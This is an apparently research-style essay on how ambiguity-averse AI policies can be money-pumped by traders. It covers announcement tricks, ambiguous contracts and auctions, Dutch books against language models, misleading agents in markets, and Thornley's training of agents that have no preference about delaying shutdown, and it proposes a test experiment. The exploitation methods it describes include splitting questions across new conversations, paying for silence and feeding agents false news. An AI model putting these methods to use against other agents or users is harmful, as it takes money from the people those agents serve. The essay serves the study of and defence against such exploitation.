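Transaction costs reduce the trader's profit. If each trade costs $k$ dollars, selling the coin ticket and buying it back earns at most

$$50W - 2k.$$

If each trade costs $5, the most the trader can make falls from $30 to $20, and ranges narrower than 20 percentage points aren't worth exploiting. But the agent can still lose $30 as long as the trades go ahead. For example, it might pay $45 plus a $5 charge, then receive $25 less another $5. A sophisticated agent that pays the trader for silence makes only one payment, so trading costs protect it less.

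Elga and Gustafsson's proof needs only a tiny loss, but a trader who can design the bet may get more than $30. For example, the trader could replace the single drug trial with the majority result of three, each with an unknown chance of passing between 20% and 80%. The chance that most of them pass could then be anywhere from 10.4% to 89.6%, which raises the ceiling to $39.60.

In the extreme case, the trader can take nearly the whole prize. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a number from 1 to 100, and the agent has no idea which. A ticket pays $100 unless a second number, drawn at random from 1 to 100, matches the one in the envelope. The chance of winning is 99% whatever the envelope contains, so a maxmin agent will pay up to $99. The trader then announces that the second number is, say, 37. Since the envelope might contain 37, the ticket's worst-case value is now zero, and the agent will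 sell it for a dollar.

An ensemble with few members limits this. Suppose there are $K$ world models that agree on the odds of each announcement. Let $v$ be the ticket's worst-case value before the announcement, as a fraction of the prize, and $m$ its average worst-case value afterwards. After each announcement, at least one model gives the lowest value, and the others can't value the ticket above the full prize. Averaging over models and announcements gives

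$$v \le \frac{m + (K-1)}{K}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v - m \le 1 - \frac1K.$$

The trader's average gain can't exceed half the prize with two models, or 80% of it with five. All these amounts scale with the prize, so a spending limit caps the loss.

### What repetition needs

After one round, the agent values the ticket at $20 and won't pay $49 for it again. To repeat the trade, the trader needs a new coin but can reuse the same drug trial, because the announcement alone reveals nothing about the trial. Once the agent sees how any of the coins landed, it can work out whether the drug passed, and the trader must find a new ambiguous event.

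The policy must also fail to learn from its losses. A network with fixed parameters can respond to earlier rounds only if they are in its input. If every deal starts a new conversation, the hundredth round looks like the first. A trader can also play one round with each of a thousand copies and collect up to $30,000, although no copy receives a second offer. The manufacturer could notice the pattern by comparing the copies' records.

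Experience with the ambiguous events doesn't always narrow the agent's range of predictions. Suppose each of its models treats trials as independent and has a fixed pass rate, 20% in one and 80% in another. After a thousand passes in a row, the first model still predicts a 20% chance of passing the next trial. Updating each model by Bayes' rule leaves the range as wide as before, so the agent must also drop models that have predicted badly, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does.

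*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) describes an auction that depends on bidders not learning. It uses their pessimism to return the auction's revenue to them without changing how they bid. With bids of 9, 6 and 1, the winner of an ordinary second-price auction pays 6. Odahara's auctioneer announces two payment rules and chooses between them only after the bids are in. Under one rule, the winner pays 6 and the other two bidders receive 3 each, while under the other rule nobody pays anything. Each bidder's worst case is what they would pay in the ordinary auction, so a maxmin bidder bids as before.

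If the bidders know exactly how often each rule applies, this method can't return any surplus. Bidders in a stable, repeated auction could learn these frequencies, so Odahara recommends the method for one-off or irregular settlements. Bidders could also cancel their exposure by insuring one another against the choice of rule. A trader who repeatedly exploits ambiguity faces the same two risks.

### Vague messages and a receiver that keeps to its plan

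The referee's announcement is an example of a general tactic in which one party releases information whose meaning the other can't determine. Economists study this as persuasion, where a sender commits to a way of producing messages and a receiver acts after seeing one. In *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, Cheng (2021) asks when the sender gains by making the messages ambiguous.

In one of Cheng's examples, a politician wants a voter to keep the status quo instead of choosing a new policy. The policy would turn out well in the good state of the world and badly in the bad state, and the two states are equally likely. The voter will choose the new policy unless the bad state has a probability of at least two thirds. When the odds of each message are known, the politician's best test confirms the good state half the time it holds and gives a second result in all other cases.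 The second result makes the bad state exactly two thirds likely, so the voter keeps the status quo whenever it appears, which is three quarters of the time.

The politician could instead reveal the state perfectly in a code, without telling the voter which message stands for which state. A maxmin voter who recalculates after either message allows for both meanings, assumes the worse one and always keeps the status quo. But before seeing a message, the same voter prefers to always choose the new policy, because the code doesn't change that plan's expected payoff. A dynamically consistent voter therefore won't always keep the status quo.

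Cheng proves that ambiguity never raises the sender's best payoff if the sender and receiver are both maxmin agents and the receiver is dynamically consistent. By the minimax theorem, the receiver's plan is also a best response to some method of producing messages with known odds. If the sender had used that method openly, it would have led to the same plan, and the sender's payoff would have been at least as high as the worst case under the ambiguous method.

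The result changes if the sender is less ambiguity-averse than the receiver. Cheng's second example starts with a test that has two equally likely results, and the receiver takes the sender's favourite action after the second. The sender then makes it ambiguous whether the test is this one or a variant that produces the second result more often, say 54.5% of the time. The receiver keeps the same plan because the original test is its worst case. A sender that weights its best and worst cases equally values this the same as getting its favourite action about 2.3 percentage points more often.

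Cheng calls this gain an ambiguity premium. Every such sender can get it, however slight the difference in attitude, if and only if some alternative to the best unambiguous test would help the sender without hurting the receiver, assuming the receiver kept to the same plan. The voter example has no such alternative, so even a less cautious politician gains nothing from ambiguity.

This means that a trader can't gain more by making vague announcements to a resolute policy than by making clear ones. A trader with a greater tolerance for ambiguity may still collect a premium, though not necessarily at the policy's expense. The protection holds only if the policy's plan is best for the messages it actually receives, so training must have covered them. The theorem also assumes that both sides consider the same range of possibilities. Cheng notes that under a different model of ambiguity aversion,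 in which the agent doesn't consider only the worst case, a sender can gain even when the receiver is equally averse.

### Contracts and auctions that use ambiguity

Keeping to a plan doesn't protect an agent that makes only one choice. Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2012), in *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms*, study a seller who doesn't know how much a maxmin buyer values an item. The seller asks the buyer to report a value and has several pricing rules, but doesn't reveal which one applies. Each rule charges most buyers exactly what they report. A buyer who considers understating the value judges that report by the one rule that gives it a worse deal. The seller's share of the possible gains grows with the number of values the buyer might have, and in the limit the seller takes all of them.

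Employers can use the same device to get more work for less money. Suppose an employer wants an agent to do a careful inspection, which costs the agent $10 and produces result X or result Y with equal odds. Two shortcuts cost nothing, one always producing X and the other always producing Y. Under any contract with known payments, the agent earns more by taking the shortcut to the better-paid result than by working carefully. If the contract pays $22 for one of the results without specifying which, careful work earns $11 on average whichever result it is, for a profit of $1. Either shortcut might earn nothing, so a maxmin agent does the careful work.

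Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) show in *Ambiguous Contracts* that an employer's gain from using ambiguous contracts can be arbitrarily large. If every outcome has a positive value to the employer and the agent has $n$ actions, an ambiguous contract can earn the employer up to $n-1$ times as much as the best ordinary one. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) works out the best contract when the employer can use only a limited amount of ambiguity.

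The gain disappears if the agent can randomise. In the inspection example, the agent can toss a coin between the two shortcuts and earn $11 on average under either payment rule, with no costs. Dütting and colleagues prove that this defence works in general for their contracts. A policy trained to maximise its lowest average payoff across the payment rules would learn to randomise, but a system that judges each action by that action's worst case would not. Di Tillio and colleagues' buyer could probably also escape by randomising among several low reports, since each rule penalises only one of them.

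An owner can also prevent this tactic by restricting which contracts the agent can accept. Dütting and colleagues show that a class of contracts is safe from it exactly when, for any two contracts in the class, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. Contracts that pay a fixed share of the proceeds meet this condition, but those that combine a base payment with a share generally don't.

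Auctions that unfold over time can take more from an agent that re-optimises. *A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity* (Bose and Daripa, 2009) gives an example of how a buyer's plan changes. The buyer would gain $10 by accepting a first offer, or $15 by refusing it and then receiving a second, cheaper one. Both of the buyer's models put the chance of both offers coming at 10%, but the chance of the first coming is 11% under one model and 20% under the other. At the start, refusing is worth $1.50 in the worst case and accepting is worth $1.10, so the buyer plans to refuse. Once the first offer arrives, the second has only a 50% chance of following under the 20% model. Refusing is then worth $7.50 in the worst case, less than the $10 from accepting, so the buyer accepts.

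Their auction repeats this choice at a series of falling prices. The seller approaches two bidders secretly, in random order, and lowers the price slightly if both refuse. Suppose each bidder gives a weight of at least 20% to losing the item by waiting. A bidder who values the item at $100 and could buy it for $95 expects to lose at least $1 by waiting, so buying now is better if the next price is only 50 cents lower. By starting high and using small steps, the seller can take nearly all of the bidders' gains. The best auction with a single round of bids would leave the top bidder about $32.

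These bidders are sophisticated, and they don't suffer a sure loss because they never pay more than the item is worth to them. They pay to avoid ambiguity at each step. Bose and Daripa note that bidders who could commit to a plan would keep at least as much as in the best single-round auction, so a resolute policy with the right plan avoids the extra extraction.

If the seller offers each price to both bidders at once, accepting becomes ambiguous too, and the seller can no longer extract nearly everything. The auction also fails if a bidder considers only finitely many distributions, as an agent with five world models does.

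A wider range of probabilities can reduce what a counterparty can extract. In *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018), a designer sells contracts to agents whose beliefs vary with their private information, and each contract must work for every belief an agent might have. The designer can take all the gains when these sets of beliefs are small, but not when they are large enough. If different agents' sets overlap enough, the designer can offer only a single contract.

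### How competition protects an exploitable agent

A mistaken valuation costs a buyer little in a competitive market. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who thinks eating an apple will save their life and values one at $10 million. They still pay the market price, but if they believe only one farm's apples will work, the farmer can charge them far more.

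Laibson applies this to a money pump. A consumer has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after, and gives each future day half the weight of the present. The consumer naively expects to weight the last two days equally when tomorrow comes. A monopolist offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 in exchange for the original amounts, which the consumer finds just as good. The next day, the consumer wants to consume sooner and accepts 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining two days. The final amounts of 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 are lower than the original ones on every day, and the monopolist has kept about a third of a unit.

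When traders compete, they offer one unit for one unit. The consumer first trades to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then back to 3, 2 and 1, and loses nothing. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove more generally that in competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. Consumers may hold any beliefs about their own future behaviour, but their preferences must be time-separable, meaning total value is a sum of separate amounts for each period. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition on preferences that also prevents such losses.

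In the 2004 version of the paper, by Yariv and Laibson, competition protects everyone from money pumps unless there are transaction costs. Even then, money pumps are plausible only when agents misjudge their own future behaviour, as naive agents do.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the coin ticket, because a worst case over models isn't a sum of separate amounts. The same competitive pressure could still limit the agent's losses. After the announcement, a rival who gives the drug an even chance still values the ticket at $50. If rivals bid $48, an agent that bought for $49 loses $1 instead of $28. The fee for silence also falls to at most $2, because a sophisticated agent no longer expects to sell for $21. But this requires rivals who know about the ticket and can buy it, and a trader who designs the ticket, employs the referee and is the only buyer has the same power as the farmer.

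Competition doesn't prevent every bad outcome. Laibson gives an example in which a sophisticated consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days and trades at fair prices to 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, but the consumer is worse off as judged on each day.

Competition doesn't protect buyers who ignore later charges either. Laibson describes a $29.99 printer that would use $2,400 of ink over four years. A rival gains little by warning customers, because those who understand the charges may prefer to keep the cheap basic product and avoid the extras. A myopic purchasing agent could lose more through such charges than through an elaborate money pump.

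### What the counterparty must know and control

To reach the $30 ceiling, a trader needs to know the agent's range of probabilities. If the range is 30% to 70%, the agent values the ticket at $30 after the announcement and refuses a bid of $21. A trader who doesn't know the range can start with a very low bid and raise it until the agent accepts, since a myopic agent accepts the first bid above its worst-case value.

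The trader doesn't need to know that the policy is exploitable. If the trader sells the ticket for $49 and then bids $21, they earn $28 if the policy sells it back and lose $1 on average if the policy keeps it. The attempt is profitable on average if the chance of the policy selling is more than one in 29.

Bose and Daripa's seller needs only a lower bound on the bidders' ambiguity, but other schemes require more precise knowledge. Chawla, Goldner and colleagues (2018), in *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer*, study a seller who offers two items in sequence to a buyer who doesn't yet know the second item's value. The buyer undervalues anything uncertain, even when the odds are known. A seller who knows exactly how strong this aversion is can earn extra revenue by linking the two prices. Chawla and colleagues prove that no single set of posted prices captures a fixed fraction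 of that extra revenue across all the buyers they consider.

The trader must also be able to make the buyback offer after the announcement but before the agent sees the coin, because once the agent sees it, the ticket is worth either $100 or nothing. To collect the fee, the trader must be able to silence everyone who might speak. If two referees know the results, silencing only one is worth nothing to the agent.

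The policy must also trust the announcement. Suppose it believes that the referee reports the truth with probability $r$ and otherwise tosses a coin to choose the announcement. After a match, the chance of heads is $rq + \tfrac12(1-r)$, which is at least $0.5 - 0.3r$. The counterparty can therefore extract at most $30r$ dollars, or 15 dollars when $r = 0.5$. A policy that ignores the announcement can't be led to sell by it, but it will also ignore honest reports that should change its beliefs.

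### The cost of declining to trade

An agent can always avoid a money pump by refusing every offer, because a sure loss is measured against making no trades. In the coin-ticket game, this means giving up only the average gain of $1 from buying at $49. But an agent whose job is to buy parts can't do that job if it refuses every offer.

A less drastic rule is to trade only when the trade doesn't lower the agent's expected wealth under any model in the ensemble. Under each model, news doesn't change expected wealth on average and no accepted trade lowers it, so the agent's expected final wealth is at least what it would have been had it refused every offer. A sure loss would make the agent poorer under every model, so no series of offers can produce one. This holds even if the agent recalculates at every step, as long as at least one model stays in the ensemble throughout.

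Like an agent that follows Thornley's rule, this one buys the coin ticket and keeps it after a match. But if it learns that the coin was loaded to give heads only a 10% chance, selling is better under every model. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* likewise presents a decision method that shows Ellsberg's pattern and, according to the essay, can't be money-pumped.

The rule gives up some of the protection that pessimism was meant to provide. An agent that owns the drug ticket will refuse $40 for it because one model values it at $80, even though another values it at only $20. A maxmin agent would take the $40 and avoid the risk of holding a ticket worth only $20.

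It also makes the agent a poor dealer. The agent will pay no more than $20 for a drug ticket and won't issue one for less than $80, while a rival that assumes even odds can buy at $49 and sell at $51. Customers will go to the rival. But how much the agent has lost depends on the true odds. On average, declining a $30 ticket costs $20 if the drug has an even chance, but saves $5 if the chance is 25%.

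## What experiments on people and trained agents show

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to money-pump a policy trained on a policy-level minimum. The closest experiments each cover only part of the question. Some test whether people keep to a plan when they don't know the odds, and others test whether training can make an agent ambiguity-averse. A growing number measure how language models lose money when they bet or trade.

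### People choosing in two stages

Philosophers doubt that it makes sense for people to stick to a plan when they would now rather do something else. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023) tested how often people stick to their plans in that situation. They gave 116 economics students at the University of Bari 35 problems each. In each problem, a student divided 40 tokens between Left and Right, and a random draw selected one side. The student kept only the tokens on that side and divided them between Left and Right again before a second draw. The student won the tokens on the side selected by the second draw.

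The students were never told the odds and had to estimate them from the share of each colour in an animated box, where squares of two colours kept changing places. For half the students, the experimenters picked one problem at random and paid half a euro per token. The other half made the same choices without pay.

Caferra and colleagues then fitted four models to each student's choices. Three assume that the student weighs the worst and best expected utilities over a range of probabilities, and they differ in whether the student is myopic, resolute or sophisticated. The fourth is ordinary expected utility. The study had no separate naive type.

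| Best-fitting type | Paid (58 students) | Unpaid (58 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5% | 9% |
| Resolute | 36% | 24% |
| Sophisticated | 2% | 0% |
| Expected utility | 57% | 67% |

Caferra and colleagues conclude that people attend more to ambiguity when money is at stake, and they report a p-value of 0.008 for the shift from expected-utility to resolute behaviour. Directly comparing the numbers of resolute students, 21 with pay and 14 without, is less convincing, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

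The resolute label is also unreliable. Before the experiment, Caferra and colleagues tested their classification method on simulated students of each type. It identified every myopic student but misclassified 38% of the expected-utility maximisers as resolute. That is slightly more than the share of paid students it classified as resolute, so most of those paid students may have been maximising expected utility. The comparison is rough, because the method chose the type with the best raw fit in the simulations but also favoured models with fewer parameters in the main analysis.

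That preference for simpler models helps explain why only one student counted as sophisticated. For most students, the sophisticated and expected-utility models fitted almost equally well, and the expected-utility model has two parameters instead of four.

The students also saw little ambiguity in the boxes. For most of them, the fitted range extended no more than 5% of the true probability on either side, so a 50% chance became 47.5% to 52.5%. A trader could take at most $2.50 a round on the coin ticket from a maxmin agent with that range. The firmest result is that few students were myopic, because the method identifies myopic people well. The experiment only weakly supports the idea that people carry out plans against their current preferences.

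### Ambiguity aversion learned from experience

An agent can learn to avoid the unknown without calculating a worst case. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* with agents that chose between two urns of ten marbles. A green marble earned a point, a red one lost a point and a white one scored nothing. The researchers first trained an ensemble of 20 networks on urns with these three colours. They then trained another network that saw only the average and spread of the ensemble's value estimates for each urn.

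The second network's training urns also contained blue marbles, which were absent from the ensemble's training. The ensemble's members disagreed about these urns, and the second network learned which outcomes tended to follow disagreement. Each blue marble subtracted a point in some runs and added one or two in others.

In the test, agents chose between an urn of white marbles and an urn containing yellow marbles, which neither the ensemble nor the second network had seen before. Agents counted as averse if they chose the white urn more often as the number of yellow marbles rose. Agents that had lost points on blue marbles showed this tendency, and agents that had gained points showed the opposite. The researchers tested five agents per training condition on 100 arrangements of each of the 66 possible mixes, for a total of 33,000 decisions per condition.

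The pattern held in two longer tasks. In one, the agents drew from the urns 20 times and had to learn the contents as they drew. In the other, they moved around a room collecting marbles for 80 steps, and agents that had bad experiences with unfamiliar marbles picked up fewer of a new grey kind.

The second network maximised its average reward, with no minimum in its objective. This supports the view that we can't infer a policy's attitude to ambiguity from its training objective. A policy can show no ambiguity aversion even when its objective was pessimistic, and can seem ambiguity-averse after training on an ordinary objective.

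An agent that simply expected new marbles to be bad would behave the same way. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that swapping the prizes for two colours would distinguish these two explanations. Their experiments don't include this swap, so they don't establish the pair of preferences that Elga and Gustafsson's proof requires.

These agents were also never offered a trade. In the 20-draw task, an agent chose repeatedly between the same two urns, but it never bought an urn, received an announcement and then got an offer to sell. The second network takes the ensemble's current disagreement as an input at every step. An announcement that increased the disagreement might therefore lead it to sell cheaply what it had just bought, but this has not been tested.

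### Training agents to have gaps in their preferences

Agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps if they remember what they have turned down, but developers first need a way to train such preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained them in simple agents that collect coins on small grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. They wanted the agents to collect coins well in both short and long runs but to have no preference between the two. They count an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

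The agent plays the same grid many times in a series. In run number $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier runs of the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by 1.11. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't simply alternate, and the best policy is to choose each length half the time.

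Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents this way and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 runs each. They scored neutrality between the two lengths from 0 (always choosing the same one) to 1 (an even split).

| Training reward | Neutrality | Share of available coin value collected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 94% |
| Discounted for repeating a length | 0.99 | 90% |

The method also worked with unequal prizes. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the coin at one length was worth up to ten times as much as the coin at the other, which means the agents chose their favoured length at most about 89% of the time.

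These results show that training can produce the gaps, but not that the agents would avoid being money-pumped. If a trader offered an agent a crate of spare parts for $41 of credit, then offered $40 for the crate, an agent that tossed a coin at each offer would make both trades a quarter of the time, losing a dollar each time. Thornley's choice rule prevents this, but it requires the agent to remember the $41, and these agents needed to forget their earlier runs for the training to work. A developer could perhaps build an agent that remembers its offers within a run but forgets everything between runs.

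Thornley and colleagues argue that an advanced agent trained this way wouldn't pay to change its chances of a long or short run, because it doesn't change them even when it can do so for free. They call the argument somewhat speculative and plan to test it on language models and on grids where the button works only some of the time.

### Language models and unknown odds

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered language models a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and an otherwise similar bet with an unknown chance. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion. Their main model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that reasons in text before it answers. When it chose between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds, it behaved almost exactly like an expected-value maximiser, switching to the gamble at about the point where the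 gamble was worth more on average.

Reasoning made the models' choices fit the standard axioms of rational choice more closely, but the reasoning model was still ambiguity-averse. This favours Elga and Gustafsson's side of the dispute, since it suggests that a capable system may have the preferences their proof assumes. But the test covers only half of what the proof needs, because a model that simply expected the unknown odds to be poor would make the same choices. The choices were also separate, so they don't show whether the model would reverse a preference after an announcement.

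The model's attitude to ambiguity also depended on context. Its ambiguity aversion rose modestly when Tak and colleagues told it to act sad, but fell when they instead added a pattern associated with sadness to the network's internal activity. A model can therefore value an unknown bet differently in different conversations even though its trained parameters stay the same.

Other work tests whether models' choices are consistent with each other. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), models' decisions on three tasks became more cautious in an orderly way as their beliefs about the situation changed, and some models were more cautious overall than others. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews earlier tests, including one in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and its choices were, on average, within 0.3% of perfect consistency with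 some utility function. In another study Andrews cites, telling a model to answer as a particular kind of expert made its choices less consistent.

As of February 2026, Andrews knew of no direct test of whether a language model's bets all fit one set of probabilities and one utility function. In such a test, a model would repeatedly divide a budget, at varying prices, among tickets that pay out in different circumstances. Economists have a similar test for the maxmin rule. Running both tests would help distinguish ambiguity-averse models from merely inconsistent ones, but neither would show how a model behaves over a series of offers.

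### Losses from mistaken probabilities

A system can lose money for certain without being pessimistic. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of various movements in share prices, then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by treating the answers as prices. Economists call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book.

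In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two non-overlapping ranges for a share's return, but 81.67% to the range that combined them. A trader could buy a ticket from the model on each of the smaller ranges for a total of $78.33, and sell it a ticket on the combined range for $81.67, where each ticket pays $100 if the return falls in its range. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, so the trader keeps $3.34.

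The guaranteed profit averaged 21 cents per $100 of such tickets against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about $20 against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately. Nobody traded with the models, so these figures measure inconsistency, not money lost.

Pessimism could produce the same kind of gap, since a maxmin agent values a ticket on the drug passing and a ticket on it failing at only $20 each. But the models were giving forecasts, not the most they would pay, and other results point to error as the cause. Adding an irrelevant note to the question, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and some notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of its answers were the same in all five repetitions.

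Andrews and Sarkar reduced GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency most by putting all 14 questions about a share in a single query, which almost eliminated it. A trader can avoid this safeguard by opening a new conversation for each question, so a developer who wants consistent prices would need to give every conversation the same record of earlier conversations.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses similar bets to check whether an agent gives the same event different probabilities under different descriptions, rates a narrow event as more likely than a wider one that includes it, or gives an event and its opposite probabilities that don't add up to one. These bets all exploit answers given at one time. A model could pass every check and still sell the coin ticket after the referee speaks, because a reversal requires only that its valuations change between offers.

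Bad bargaining is also usually an error. The models that Bergemann and colleagues studied accepted prices that left them worse off than no deal, even without unknown odds.

### Losses from persuasion and false data

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which helps a trader who deals with many of them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter model trade on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors were so alike that all ten provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Training on comparisons between better and worse responses was part of the cause. In one family of models, it raised the correlation between the copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion.

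Begin and colleagues also told some agents to mislead the others, and compared trading in a market with open debate. With nine honest agents out of ten, debate produced the right answer 74% of the time and the market 68%. With only one honest agent, debate fell to 44% and the market to 60%. The agents in the market saw prices but no arguments, which gave the misleading majority less influence. So a counterparty that talks to a purchasing agent may gain more by persuading it of something false than by exploiting its attitude to ambiguity.

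False information can cost an agent money even when its reasoning is sound. In a simulation of one month's trading on past share prices, *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found that a language-model agent earned 11.6% with genuine news, 7.8% with no news and 5.3% when some of the news was false. These losses don't count as money pumps, because the person supplying the false news knows something the agent doesn't. An experiment on money pumps has to exclude them by making every announcement true and telling the agent what the trader will do.

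### A direct test with the coin ticket

An experimenter could test trained policies on the coin ticket. The simulator would contain two world models, one giving the drug a 20% chance of passing its trial and the other 80%. Copies of the same network would train on the same games with different objectives. One copy would maximise the lower of its average results under the two models, measured over complete games. Others would learn by the methods that should make them sophisticated, naive or myopic, and a control would maximise its average result with the drug's chance of passing set at 50%.

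The trader would make the offers in both orders. In one game, the agent can buy the ticket for $49 before the announcement and is then offered $21 for it. In another, the agent can buy the ticket for $49 only after the announcement. In a third, the agent starts with the ticket and can pay $28 not to hear the announcement. If it declines, it hears the announcement and is then offered $21 for the ticket.

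| Type | Ticket, then announcement and bid | Announcement, then ticket | Owns ticket, offered silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Buys and sells, losing $28 | Declines | Refuses to pay, then sells |
| Naive | Buys and sells, losing $28 | Declines | Refuses to pay, then sells |
| Sophisticated | Declines | Declines | Pays $28 |
| Resolute | Buys and holds | Buys | Refuses to pay and holds |
| Expected-utility control | Buys and holds | Buys | Refuses to pay and holds |

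The game that starts with the announcement tests whether a policy has learned a whole plan. A new worst-case calculation at that point values the ticket at $20. But always buying the ticket, whichever announcement comes, gains $1 on average whatever the drug's chance, so training on complete games should lead the policy to buy.

Myopic and naive policies behave alike in all three games. To tell them apart, the trader could add an offer before the announcement: a $10 voucher that lets the agent buy the ticket for $30 afterwards. A myopic policy assigns no value to the voucher and refuses it. A naive policy buys the voucher, planning to use it, but after the announcement it values the ticket at only $20, so it leaves the voucher unused and loses the $10.

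The resolute policy and the control also give the same answers, much as resolute students resembled expected-utility maximisers in Caferra and colleagues' simulations. The policy and the control should differ when the agent chooses between the coin ticket for $1 and a free ticket on the drug. One new copy of the agent would train only on choices between the coin and the drug passing, and another only on choices between the coin and the drug failing. Both copies should pay the dollar for the coin under a policy-level minimum, but at most one should under any single probability for the drug. The copies have to train separately because a copy trained on both drug tickets could use them to hedge each other.

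The effect of memory needs a separate comparison. In the games above, forgetting does no harm because a network that sees only the current offer can learn to refuse $21 every time. The experimenter could add games in which the agent starts with a ticket on a loaded coin that lands heads only 10% of the time. The agent learns the odds at the start, then hears the same kind of announcement and receives the same $21 bid. If three-quarters of games use the loaded coin and the rest are the game with silence for sale, a network with memory should sell the loaded ticket and keep the fair one. A network without memory does best by selling both and paying $28 for silence when the trader offers it. The control without memory should do the same, which would show that this loss comes from forgetting rather than pessimism.

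Some games should use an announcement that has nothing to do with the coin or the drug. A maxmin agent would still value the ticket at $50, so a policy that sells it for $21 is making a mistake that maxmin preferences don't explain. This check matters most for language models, whose prices may change after any announcement, even an irrelevant one.

The experimenter should also vary how often the trader appears in training. If a policy's training score is within 10 cents of the best possible, the bound rules out the $28 loss when the trader appears in 1% of episodes, but not when it appears in 0.1%. Testing the policy on prices and kinds of announcement left out of training would measure how well it handles offers the bound doesn't cover.
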